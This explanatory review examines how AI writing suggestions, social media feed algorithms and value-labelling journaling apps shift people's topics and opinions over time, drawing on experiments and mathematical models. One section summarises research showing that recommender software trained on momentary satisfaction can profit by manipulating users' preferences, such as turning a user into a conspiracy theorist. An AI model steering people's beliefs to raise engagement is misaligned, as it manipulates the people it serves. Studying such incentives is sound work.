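One participant said of the first step, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one critical suggestion after another because "they weren't wrong". Fake news and harassment are real problems, so each suggestion was reasonable by itself, but the post became one-sided because nothing prompted the writer to return to the benefits.

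Participants felt in control throughout. One pointed to the suggestions they had rejected as evidence that the assistant hadn't influenced them. Participants could reject or edit any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered. Some who disagreed with a suggestion still wrote about its topic by arguing against it.

Three of the 19 participants found the assistant a constant intrusion, and one of them, a trained writer, typed quickly so that suggestions wouldn't have time to appear. Others trusted it more as they used it, and two began to accept suggestions without reading them to the end.

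Bhat and colleagues also analyzed records of 1,291 writing sessions from Jakesch and colleagues' experiment. People with an assistant took about 250 seconds on average, and those who wrote alone took 269, even though the assistant supplied about 31% of the text in the assisted sessions. Judging suggestions seems to have taken up much of the time people saved by writing less.

A language model sorted the suggestions and posts into 20 topics. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person would write about it by 3.97. If 20% of people would otherwise have mentioned loneliness, seeing a suggestion about it would raise that share to about 50%. In the text that people typed themselves, the odds rose by a factor of 1.65, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

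These figures overstate the assistant's influence, because it based its suggestions on what people had already typed. Someone who began a sentence about loneliness would tend to get suggestions about loneliness. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than those who wrote alone, while people with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and family.

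Someone who writes a diary entry before the app responds has already finished the step that these suggestions interrupted. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows "the seed [of the idea] is mine". The next day's prompt comes before the writer starts, but if it is a question, it leaves them more to do than a finished sentence would, because they still have to find the answer in their own life.

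### Months with a different feed

A feed algorithm is software that chooses which posts social media users see and in what order. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest experiments on feed algorithms on those platforms around the 2020 American election. In an experiment with more than 20,000 users on each platform, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some people's usual feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Over three months, these people spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and dislike of the other party did not measurably change. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) also found no measurable change in attitudes when Facebook reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months.

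These results count against the idea that any large change to a feed soon changes what people believe. But Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta took emergency measures against misinformation during part of the study. The algorithmic feed may therefore have contained less misinformation than normal, which would make any benefit from leaving it harder to detect. Most participants had also used that feed for years before the experiment.

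An experiment on X suggests that this history matters. In the summer of 2023, users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Working without X's help, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand and the rest the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of starting to use the algorithm separately from the effects of stopping.

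The table shows the effect of each switch in standard deviations, compared with people who kept the feed they already had.

| What the researchers measured | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
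| All opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Use of X | +0.14 | −0.06 |

Switching the algorithm on moved several opinions in a conservative direction, while switching it off had no clear effect on any of them. The effects were small but noticeable in individual answers: 25% of people who switched to the algorithm considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. About three times as many people took part in the switching-off half of the experiment, so a shortage of data can't explain why it showed no clear effect.

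Gauthier and colleagues traced part of the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed somewhat more conservative posts and less than half as many posts from news organizations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow those accounts and see their posts. This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where years of algorithmic recommendations had already shaped which accounts people followed.

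Another explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from those who don't. They were older, more likely to have a college degree, and used X more for news. The results remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but the groups might also differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much people like to be in control. The direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023, and the shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents rather than Democrats.

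If early recommendations have lasting effects, a journaling company could run a misleading test. Suppose it stopped using value profiles for half of its long-standing users and found no difference between the two groups a few months later. The profiles might still have changed people in both groups during their first weeks, and those people might since have subscribed to newsletters about family life or got into the habit of writing about their parents. To detect this, the company would have to randomize people when they first install the app. For the same reason, deleting a profile may not undo its earlier effects.

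Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most like a feed ranked by labels. For ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign, they used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for anti-democratic behaviour, and the extension moved these posts up or down. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

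A model's labels can therefore change how people feel by changing which posts they see first, even over ten days. Gauthier and colleagues found no such change in feelings towards the other party, probably because X's algorithm altered many kinds of content at once. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts most likely to affect those feelings. An app that repeatedly selects for one value is more like Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, but liking another party slightly more is a much smaller change than coming to care less about one's career.

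### Feeds ranked by values

Two recent systems rank feeds by the values that posts express. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, whose formula uses the 19 Schwartz values, tested whether people could recognize feeds ranked this way. In their first experiment, 141 people saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in the platform's order and the other ranked by a value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They had to say which version expressed more of that value.

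People chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Assuming they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize the value, they recognized it in about half of the comparisons. Accuracy was 90% for caring, 62% for freedom of action, and 47% for avoiding upsetting others. The last figure is no better than guessing, although only 17 people saw that comparison.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one value later identified their own feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed several. By the same reasoning, the people who changed several recognized their feed in only about a quarter of the comparisons. A profile built from a diary would usually combine many values, so even someone who knew about it might find its influence on the suggestions hard to spot.

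The sliders also showed that what people value can differ from what they want to read. Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the average correlation between their settings and their questionnaire answers was 0.39. For example, someone who values achievement may be tired of reading about other people's promotions. An app that takes its weights from a diary would therefore often misjudge what the writer wants to see, even if it identified their values perfectly.

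A feed ranked without regard to values still promotes some over others. By the model's scores, pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in participants' original feeds. The feeds people designed for themselves gained most in values such as caring and equality. This is a good argument for letting people rank content by values.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a ready-made list can miss values that matter to a particular culture. *Alexandria*, a browser extension for X, is meant to reduce this problem with a much longer list. To make the list, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) started with 145 values from six sources, including Rokeach's survey, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and studies of what people want from online communities. They removed values that a model couldn't identify in a single post, which left 111, then merged those that usually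 appeared in the same posts, which left 78.

The extension scores posts in much the same way, except that it rates each value as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). Users choose which values to promote or demote and how strongly. Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 people who tried a list from one source and then the full library, and ten preferred the library. Several became more aware of the values in their feeds. One participant saw "obedient" on the list, thought of videos about traditional wives and realized they didn't want to see those videos. These responses support the view that a list can give people useful words, at least when they can look through it and reject what they dislike.

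In a larger experiment, 257 people used the extension for ten minutes. Kolluri and colleagues gave 44 of them the full library and the others a list from a single source. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on "equality" was 0.50 with a shorter list and 0.07 with the library. People with the library also gave positive weights to related values such as "care, compassion, empathy" and "broadminded", so Kolluri and colleagues suggest that they were expressing their preferences more precisely. Some may simply have overlooked "equality" among 78 options. Either way, anyone who used the weights to judge how much people cared about equality would reach very different conclusions depending on which list people had.

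People also need help finding values in a long list. *Alexandria* first shows five values and then recommends others similar to the ones the user promotes. One of those five, "Knowledge, informativeness", was the most widely used value among people who had the library, with 89% using it. Nobody tested a different opening screen, so it may simply be a popular value. But the order in which software shows a long list could influence people's choices much as a short list does.

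Kolluri and colleagues asked people who had the shorter lists what was missing. Eighty-four people named something, and the library of 78 values covered about two-thirds of their answers. The answers it didn't cover included great wealth, queerness and the values of particular cultures. Designers can therefore leave out fewer values by adding categories, but some people will still find their main concern missing.

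Neither project tested whether people's own values changed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues ran each experiment in a single session and say they can't predict the effects of long-term use. They also say a platform's usual algorithm might learn from what people click in a value-ranked feed and then promote similar content. Researchers have studied feedback loops like this mainly in simulations.

### Why the results differ

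Most of the effects on opinions came from assistants that researchers had instructed to take a side. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 86% of the complete sentences the models suggested supported the intended view. Few companies would instruct a journaling app to argue that family matters more than work, and Bhat and colleagues caution that neutral assistants may have weaker effects.

Results from assistants without such instructions are mixed. Thiemo Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) found little sign that an assistant introduced gender bias into students' writing, but the assistant showed no measurable bias. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) tested a model with no instruction to favour a particular culture on 118 people from India and the United States. Its suggestions led Indian participants to write in a more Western style, which suggests that a model can influence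 people in a direction its designers didn't choose.

A journaling app with a fixed list of values is probably most like the assistants that Poddar and colleagues tested. It may ask about caring far more often than about ambition or faith, without arguing that caring is good. The evidence that this changes what people write about is stronger than the evidence that it changes what they believe. A change of topic could still matter, since people who write about caring every night may have less opportunity to think through a decision about work.

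The amount of biased material may matter more than the length of the experiment. Six minutes with a one-sided assistant moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, while seven weeks with X's algorithm moved them by 0.12. Most of the assistant's suggestions supported one side, whereas X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts only from about 15% to 17%. A prompt that draws on a profile every evening could be closer to the assistant in this respect if the profile contains only one or two strong values.

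The experiments also differed in when they measured opinions. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people minutes after they finished writing, and the effect might have faded as quickly as the one in Rahman and colleagues' chatbot trial. The feed experiments lasted longer, but people generally kept the altered feed until the final survey, so the results don't show how long an opinion lasts once the recommendations stop.

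Political news also differs from private reflection. People hear about politics from friends, television and other websites, so a new feed changes only part of what they encounter. An app's question about why someone spends Sunday evenings with their father could have more influence, because few other sources ask it. But people know much more about their own father than about the war in Ukraine, so they should find it easier to dismiss a suggestion about him that doesn't fit.

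The kind of belief probably matters too. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues changed within weeks because they are more flexible than political identities, which may take much longer to change. If private values work the same way, the person who turned down the promotion might become less willing to consider the next job offer long before they stopped thinking of themselves as ambitious. A two-month trial that measured only how they saw themselves would not detect that change.

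## Mathematical models of labelling and recommendation over time

None of the experiments so far followed people through a year of labels and suggestions. Researchers therefore use mathematical models, which can simulate any length of time, to work out where a feedback loop would end. The result depends on the rules they choose for how people change, which are often guesses.

### A value that no suggestion mentions

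The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Take the writer of the 100 journal entries described earlier, who devotes a fifth of them to spiritual meaning, which has no category in the app. Call this share x, with a starting value x₀ of 0.20. Each week the app's suggestions, which never mention spiritual life, replace a fraction p of the attention the writer would have given it:

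next week's x = (1 − p) × x

If p is 0.1, the share after ten weeks is 0.20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.07, and it keeps falling towards zero.

Most people would not be so passive. A funeral or a religious festival brings the subject back whatever the app asks about. A second number, r, can represent this pull towards the person's own concerns. Each week it closes a fraction r of the gap between the current share and the original one:

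next week's x = x − p × x + r × (x₀ − x)

The share stops changing when the weekly loss equals the weekly gain, which happens at x₀ × r / (p + r).

| Weekly push from the app (p) | Weekly pull back (r) | Share after ten weeks | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 7.0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 11.1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 15.0% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 18.2% | 10% |

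The long-run share depends only on the ratio of r to p, and how fast the share gets there depends on their sum. In both rows where r equals p, the writer ends up with half as many spiritual entries as before. But over a four-week trial, the share would fall from 20% to 14% when both are 0.1 and only to 19% when both are 0.01, so a short trial could easily miss the slower decline.

Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for people whose private writing is labelled by software, and it may not stay constant. Someone who gets bored with the prompts will start to ignore them, which lowers p, and someone who has stopped writing about prayer may lose the habit, which lowers r. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, recommend formal models to anticipate how a system will affect its users, but stress that modellers have to consider what can be measured.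 Until someone measures p and r, this model can show which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are.

Some evidence supports the pull itself. The rule is a simple case of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe people who listen to others but stay attached to their first opinion. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), experiments have supported that model in small and medium-sized groups. Those experiments tested how people influence one another, so they can't provide a value of r for someone using an app alone.

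### When suggestions follow the profile

In this illustration the app influences the person's writing but not the reverse, because the app never mentions spiritual life however much the person writes about it. Suggestions about a value on the list do respond to the writing, but this needn't cause drift. If every value had a category and the app asked about each in proportion to its share of the journal, the suggestions would match what the person already wrote. Drift begins when the software favours whichever value already has the largest share.

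Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, modelled this case with one reader and a news site. The reader's opinion lies between −1 and 1. It moves by much the same rule, with a pull from the starting opinion and a push from each headline. Every article is entirely for (+1) or against (−1), and the reader is likelier to click on one they agree with:

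chance of a click = ½ + ½ × opinion × article's position

The site mostly recommends whichever side has the better click rate so far. Suppose a reader starts at 0.2, mildly in favour. They click on 60% of favourable articles and 40% of unfavourable ones, so the site will probably settle on favourable ones. If it shows nothing else, and the articles influence the reader as much as the starting opinion does, the reader's opinion settles at 0.6. They then click on 80% of the articles they see. The site gets more clicks because the reader has become more extreme, although nobody designed it to change opinions. Rossi and colleagues found that showing more articles at random weakens the effect but reduces clicks.

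The model assumes that headlines influence even people who don't click on them. This fits the experiments in which writing suggestions influenced people who rejected them. The model also assumes that no article is balanced. Journal prompts can be similarly one-sided, because a question about family is entirely about family even if family is only slightly ahead of other values in the writer's profile.

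A survey can miss changes like these. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) applies the same rule to a whole population. In one example, the recommendations have the same spread as people's original opinions, and each person receives one at random and keeps receiving it. If people have no attachment to their starting opinion, each ends up with the opinion they were shown. Almost everyone has then changed their mind, but the overall spread of opinions is unchanged.

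### Interests that run away

Rossi's reader settles at 0.6 because something pulls them back. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when nothing does. They call a loop degenerate if it carries a person's interests ever further from where they began. In the simplest version, each showing of an item changes the person's interest in it like this:

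next interest = (1 + k) × interest + b

If k is greater than 0, the interest grows exponentially in one direction or the other, unless it starts at the balance point. If k is between −2 and 0, the interest settles at −b/k. The off-list model settles, with k = −(p + r) and b = r × x₀. In this framework, whether an interest can grow without limit depends on how people respond to repetition, and the recommender affects only how fast it grows.

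Jiang and colleagues then simulated five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100 for 5,000 rounds. A click raised the simulated user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and ignoring the item lowered it. Under this rule, interest in anything shown often enough must eventually rise or fall without limit, so the simulation could only compare how quickly this happened. Four of the recommenders soon narrowed both what they showed and what the user liked most to the same five items. The fifth, which chose at random, was much slower.

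In simulations, a recommender with perfect information about a user's interests drove those interests to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that estimated them from clicks. If real users behaved like the simulated ones, an app with more accurate labels could narrow their interests sooner.

The best remedy in the simulations was to keep exploring at random while steadily adding new items, so that the user never saw any single item too often. This worked for recommenders that explored, but not for those that always served the user's strongest interests. Jiang and colleagues also count a category of items as an item, so a fixed taxonomy makes this remedy difficult. An app can find a new article about caring every day, but with only 19 values it must keep returning to some of them.

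The weak point is the assumption that repetition strengthens an interest without limit, since people also get bored. Jiang and colleagues themselves cite a 2015 study of Facebook in which users' own choices did more than the algorithm to narrow the news they read.

### Predicting a shift before release

A company could try to find out how a new recommender would affect its users before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to do this with records that many companies already have:

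1. Collect histories of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's current preferences from their history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the test is whether the inferred ones predict the person's next choice.
3. Have the new recommender pick items for a simulated user, predict the user's choice, add it to the history and repeat.
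4. Compare the resulting preferences with changes that the designers consider safe.

A safe shift is a change in preferences that designers trust not to be a problem. Carroll and colleagues suggest two candidates. One is no change at all from the person's starting preferences. The other is the "natural" shift that would occur if the recommendations were random, which is a rough substitute for having no recommender. To measure how far a recommender departs from a safe shift, they take each item the person chose and calculate

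value under the person's new preferences − value under the safe preferences

then add up the differences. A large total means that people have come to like things they would otherwise not have cared for. It signals a need for closer inspection and doesn't prove harm, since a person might be glad to have discovered jazz.

The test of the method used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Users behaved more predictably when their preferences were near certain points, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving their preferences toward those points. The table shows how valuable the chosen items were according to three versions of the users' preferences.

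| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but users gained nothing from what they chose when judged by their starting preferences. The penalty largely fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that many companies would be reluctant to accept.

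The penalized recommender did best on the last two measures partly because its training rewarded it for them. The simulated users followed a rule from economic theory, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a recommender could do better by manipulating users. The simulations therefore show that the method can detect and reduce a shift where one exists, but not that real recommenders cause such shifts.

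The estimates were also too high for the worst recommender. When the method had to infer preferences from choices, it correctly ranked the recommenders with and without the penalty, but it estimated a total of 7.17 across the three measures for a version without the penalty, when the true total was 3.36.

Values missing from the list would cause a further problem. If a journaling app's list left out spiritual life, random prompts drawn from that list as a "natural" baseline would never mention it. The writer's spiritual entries would decline much as they did under the personalized prompts, and the method would class the decline as natural.

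### When changing people pays

The off-list writer changes as a side effect, and the app gains nothing from it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains how training can instead reward software for changing people. In its example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing one would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The software is scored on Bob's satisfaction at each moment, so it loses 100 points for the first theory it shows him and gains 100 for each one after that, for a total of 100 points by the third. If it plans at least three steps ahead, its best strategy is to convert Bob, even though its designers only meant to satisfy him.

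Standard mathematical models of training leave out this problem because they score every outcome with one fixed reward function. In the model by Carroll and colleagues, the reward depends on the person's state of mind, which the software can alter. Designers then have to decide which state of mind to use when scoring outcomes.

One apparent solution, using the person's original preferences, prevents people from changing their minds. In another example, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences at the outset, when he approves of some unhealthy thought patterns. Training it to satisfy those preferences would lead it to encourage the patterns, even if he would have come to question them. A journaling app that fixed someone's profile in the first week would have a similar fault.

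Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find a flaw in each.

| Whose preferences judge the result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Changing the person can pay, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the person approves afterwards |
| The person's at the start | The person can't change their mind |
| Those the person would have had without the software | The software can't help anyone improve on that, and some unwanted influence remains |
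| The person's at each moment, provided the software leaves their development unaltered | There may be almost nothing it can do |
| The person's at the next moment only | Quick tricks such as clickbait still pay |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must decide what people ought to want |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must prefer the result to having no software | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

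The fourth rule is the "natural" baseline from the 2022 paper, so the team is partly criticizing its own earlier proposal. It doesn't conclude that all influence is bad, since people use therapy and teaching software in order to change.

These arguments are proofs about small invented examples. They show that an incentive exists under stated conditions, but not whether any product responds to it. Many value-based tools wouldn't meet the conditions. The formula that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used only multiplies scores by weights, so it can cause drift, but it isn't optimized for any long-term goal that drift would advance. The incentive would appear if a company trained its prompts to maximize the number of entries per month. If people who write about family write more often, the training would favour prompts that steered writers towards family, whatever they had wanted from the journal.

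*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) builds on this work and argues that developers should govern how a system influences preferences over time rather than treat preferences as a fixed target. It divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, each of which can change. The simpler models above instead represent a person's view of a subject with a single number, so they can't describe someone who now picks the family prompt every evening but is as ambitious as ever.

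### The lock-in hypothesis

Feedback can also occur across a whole population that shares one language model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that language models learn people's beliefs and make people more confident in those beliefs by repeating them back, and that developers then train new versions on what those people write. They call the end point lock-in, where one set of beliefs or values stays dominant and alternatives fade. They support the idea with a mathematical proof, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

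In the mathematical model, a group of people and one AI all try to estimate the same unknown quantity. In each round:

1. Each person makes an imprecise observation of their own.
2. The AI combines everybody's current beliefs, giving each person's a weight of λ₁.
3. Each person combines their own observations with the AI's belief, which they give a weight of λ₂.

The trouble arises in the third step. People treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it already contains their own. They count the same evidence twice and become too confident, and the AI then absorbs that excess confidence. If N is the number of people plus the AI, the group is certain to miss the truth when

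(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and certain to reach it otherwise. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough, so lock-in doesn't require anyone to trust the AI very much.

This follows from the assumptions, but the theorem doesn't show how far from the truth the group ends up. People may also trust an AI less when they know how many others it draws on. Qiu and colleagues mention other forces that could prevent lock-in, such as fact-checking and abilities that AI acquires without learning from people.

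The formula is more reassuring for a private journal. With one writer and one app, N − 1 is 1, so a mistaken belief locks in only if λ₁ × λ₂ exceeds 1. If the app takes the writer's entries at full weight (λ₁ = 1), the writer would have to trust the profile more than their own observations. That condition is hard to meet, though people who are unsure of themselves might meet it. The group version becomes relevant again if the company retrains its labelling model on labels that users left uncorrected, since many users may never have checked them.

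### Simulated believers and real conversations

In Qiu and colleagues' simulation, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority that read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and revised their opinions according to how much they had been told to trust it. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale.

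Some agreement was to be expected, because the simulated people had instructions to consult a supposed expert and never received new evidence. Their convergence near an extreme instead of in the middle is more surprising. But this may be a tendency of the one model that simulated them all, and real people might respond differently.

The real data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues used a language model to list the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped into broader clusters. They then measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were:

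diversity = 1 − log(average of T / S) / log T

Here T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and S is the size of the smallest cluster that contains both members of a randomly chosen pair. In a tree of a million concepts, diversity is 0.5 if the smallest cluster containing each pair has 1,000 concepts, and 1 if only the whole tree contains both members of every pair. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

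Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The evidence for a general decline is therefore mixed.

Qiu and colleagues also checked whether the trend in diversity bent downwards on the days when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden bend on one of those days suggests that the new version caused it. On the main measure, they found a downward bend at all three switches they could test. Two of these results were robust to other measures, but the result for the last GPT-3.5 update was ambiguous.

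A further analysis followed the heaviest 1% of users to check that the bends didn't just reflect different people arriving. All six versions pointed to lower diversity after an update, but only two were statistically significant, and the version using the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

These results are consistent with a feedback loop but don't establish one. A new version may differ from the old one in style, skill and what it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change what people ask. The hypothesis is that the change comes from retraining on what users wrote, which the data can't show. The measure also counts the subjects people raised, and someone can ask fewer moral questions without changing their moral views. Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and call for randomized experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters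 a chatbot's replies.

*MemBubble* (2026) tests one part of the feedback loop between a user and a model that remembers past interactions. It examines how the model's answers to open-ended tasks become less varied when the model draws on that memory. But the paper uses fixed histories, so it can't show what happens as the user reacts and the memory changes again.

### What behaviour alone can't reveal

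Two of the researchers behind the lock-in hypothesis have since studied individual users and found that even a complete record of someone's choices may not be enough to tell what they want. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a person who repeatedly chooses among options that sometimes help. Suppose this person notices every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. A journal prompt that helps 40% of the time will seem to help 70% of the time (40% plus half of the other 60%). The person will then choose exactly as an unbiased person would if the prompt did help 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that no one can tell the two people apart by watching their choices for any length of time.

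Biechy and colleagues show that confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, can keep a person choosing an inferior option forever. They also show that an observer can detect the bias by making the favoured option fail repeatedly and seeing whether the person gives it up. In a diary app, this test would mean deliberately giving people useless prompts, which few would want. It is still unknown whether an observer could detect the bias just by watching.

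The off-list model has a similar ambiguity. If 10% of a journal is about spiritual life, the writer may always have written that much, or may have written 20% before an app with equal p and r halved it. Pausing the suggestions could show which is true. With r at 0.1, the second writer's share would rise to 15% in about seven weeks, while the first writer's would stay at 10%. But if the app had changed the writer's own concerns, the share would not recover, and the pause would reveal as little as switching off X's algorithm did.

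## Alternatives to a fixed list, and the rules that apply

The simplest change a journaling app could make is to add "none of these" to its list. Like the 100 invented entries, this option would show that the list has gaps but not what is missing, and a model may choose it too rarely or too often. People may do no better, since most participants in the survey experiments picked one of the options offered. Still, "none of these" is worth including because it takes little effort to add.

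### Letting users correct, compare or hide labels

The evidence for an edit button is better. In Swann and Hill's experiment, people who could respond to a wrong description held on to their own view of themselves better than those who couldn't. Most of the app users Kim and colleagues surveyed also wanted to be able to correct the software, though that doesn't show they would use the button.

MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by researchers at the University of Minnesota, let users tag any film with words or short phrases of their own choosing. In 2007, it tested one-click ratings for these tags. *Nurturing Tagging Communities* (Sen, 2009) describes the experiment, which gave about 4,750 users a thumbs-up button, a thumbs-down button or both. Over 100 days, 5% of users with only the thumbs-up button rated tags, compared with 10% of those with only the thumbs-down button and 14% of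 those with both. Users with both buttons gave more than twice as many thumbs-down ratings as thumbs-up ratings.

A company shouldn't assume that writers agree with every label they leave unchanged, although most people probably care more about a label on their own diary than about a stranger's tag on a film. An edit button helps only with labels that people recognize as wrong, and participants in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments corrected only about half of the false answers. Letting writers type in a value that isn't on the list would help more.

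An app could also show labels from several lists side by side. Next to the entry about Sunday evenings, "caring" from the Schwartz values and "loyalty" from moral foundations theory would show the writer that the label depends on the list. There is little evidence for this approach. Most of the people Kolluri and colleagues interviewed preferred a library built from six lists to a single list, but that library merged the lists instead of showing where they differ. If the labels from three lists all relate to family, the writer may also mistake them for three independent opinions, even though one model produced them all from the same sentence.

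A fourth option is to show labels only when the writer asks for them. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people who were journaling often found unrequested AI prompts intrusive, and another in which suggestions made after writing preserved people's sense of authorship better than suggestions made during it. In an earlier MovieLens experiment, 36% of the users who saw the most tags disliked the tagging features, compared with 13% of those who saw only their own tags.

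However, hiding a label doesn't stop the software from using it to choose tomorrow's question. If the app still uses hidden labels this way, the writer has lost the best chance to spot a mistake. Hiding labels therefore makes most sense if the app also waits for permission before using them.

### Open vocabularies also converge

A more radical option is to drop the list and describe each entry in fresh words. Tagging sites are the closest precedent, because their users could write whatever they liked. In *tagging, communities, vocabulary, evolution*, Sen, Lam and colleagues (2006) studied the introduction of tags on MovieLens. They randomly divided 3,366 users into four groups for a month, and nobody could see another group's tags. Sen's thesis gives the full results.

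The researchers sorted the tags into three kinds: factual ("james bond"), subjective ("overrated") and personal ("my dvds"). The table leaves out a few tags that fitted none of the three.

| What users saw | Factual | Subjective | Personal | Average users per tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own tags | 38% | 24% | 39% | 1.10 |
| A random selection of their group's tags | 37% | 60% | 3% | 1.27 |
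| Their group's most popular tags | 82% | 9% | 9% | 1.31 |
| Tags recommended from similar films | 67% | 20% | 12% | 1.73 |

The four groups ended up with very different vocabularies, and people had more tags in common when they could see each other's. A user's first tag also tended to be of the same kind as the tags they had already seen, especially if they had seen many. Habit mattered too, as people reused one of their own earlier tags about half of the time, compared with about 27% if they had chosen at random.

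It is less certain that the way MovieLens selected tags caused each group's particular mix. Members of a group influenced one another, so the experiment in effect compared four communities, and a few keen early users could have pushed any of them in one direction. Sen therefore does not attribute the differences to the selection method. One user later spent an hour sorting nudity in films into nine categories. By 2009, 137 people had used these tags and the community had almost abandoned its earlier term, so one person's categories had become something close to a fixed list within an open vocabulary.

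People can also converge without seeing each other's words. Bollen and Halpin (2009), in *The Role of Tag Suggestions in Folksonomies*, had 222 people tag 11 websites. About half saw the seven most popular tags for each site on the bookmarking service Delicious, and the others saw no suggestions. The suggestions matched 57% of the tags from people who saw them and 35% of the tags from people who didn't. In both groups, a few tags became very common and most stayed rare, though the group that saw suggestions had fewer rare tags. Bollen and Halpin conclude that shared background knowledge matters much more than imitation, and they criticize the MovieLens study for comparing its results with an unrealistic baseline in which all kinds of tag are equally likely.

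Suggestions can also help people think of words. Among MovieLens users who never tagged anything, 68% of those shown no suggestions said they couldn't think of a tag, compared with 40% in the other groups. Someone who struggles to describe what they care about might similarly prefer a few imperfect words to none.

In a journaling app, a model would write the open labels, which could make convergence stronger. If the model is given its earlier labels, it may repeat a phrase such as "family time" because it has already been used. Even if it isn't, every user's labels come from the same model, which tends to produce the same phrases. Many users' diaries could then end up with similar labels, even though no user had seen anyone else's.

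### Categories built from the data up

Developers can also collect the writing first and let software find the categories. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described an early system of this kind in 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out how it works:

1. A model summarizes each conversation, for example by stating its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
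3. A model names and describes each cluster.
4. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad themes down to narrow ones.

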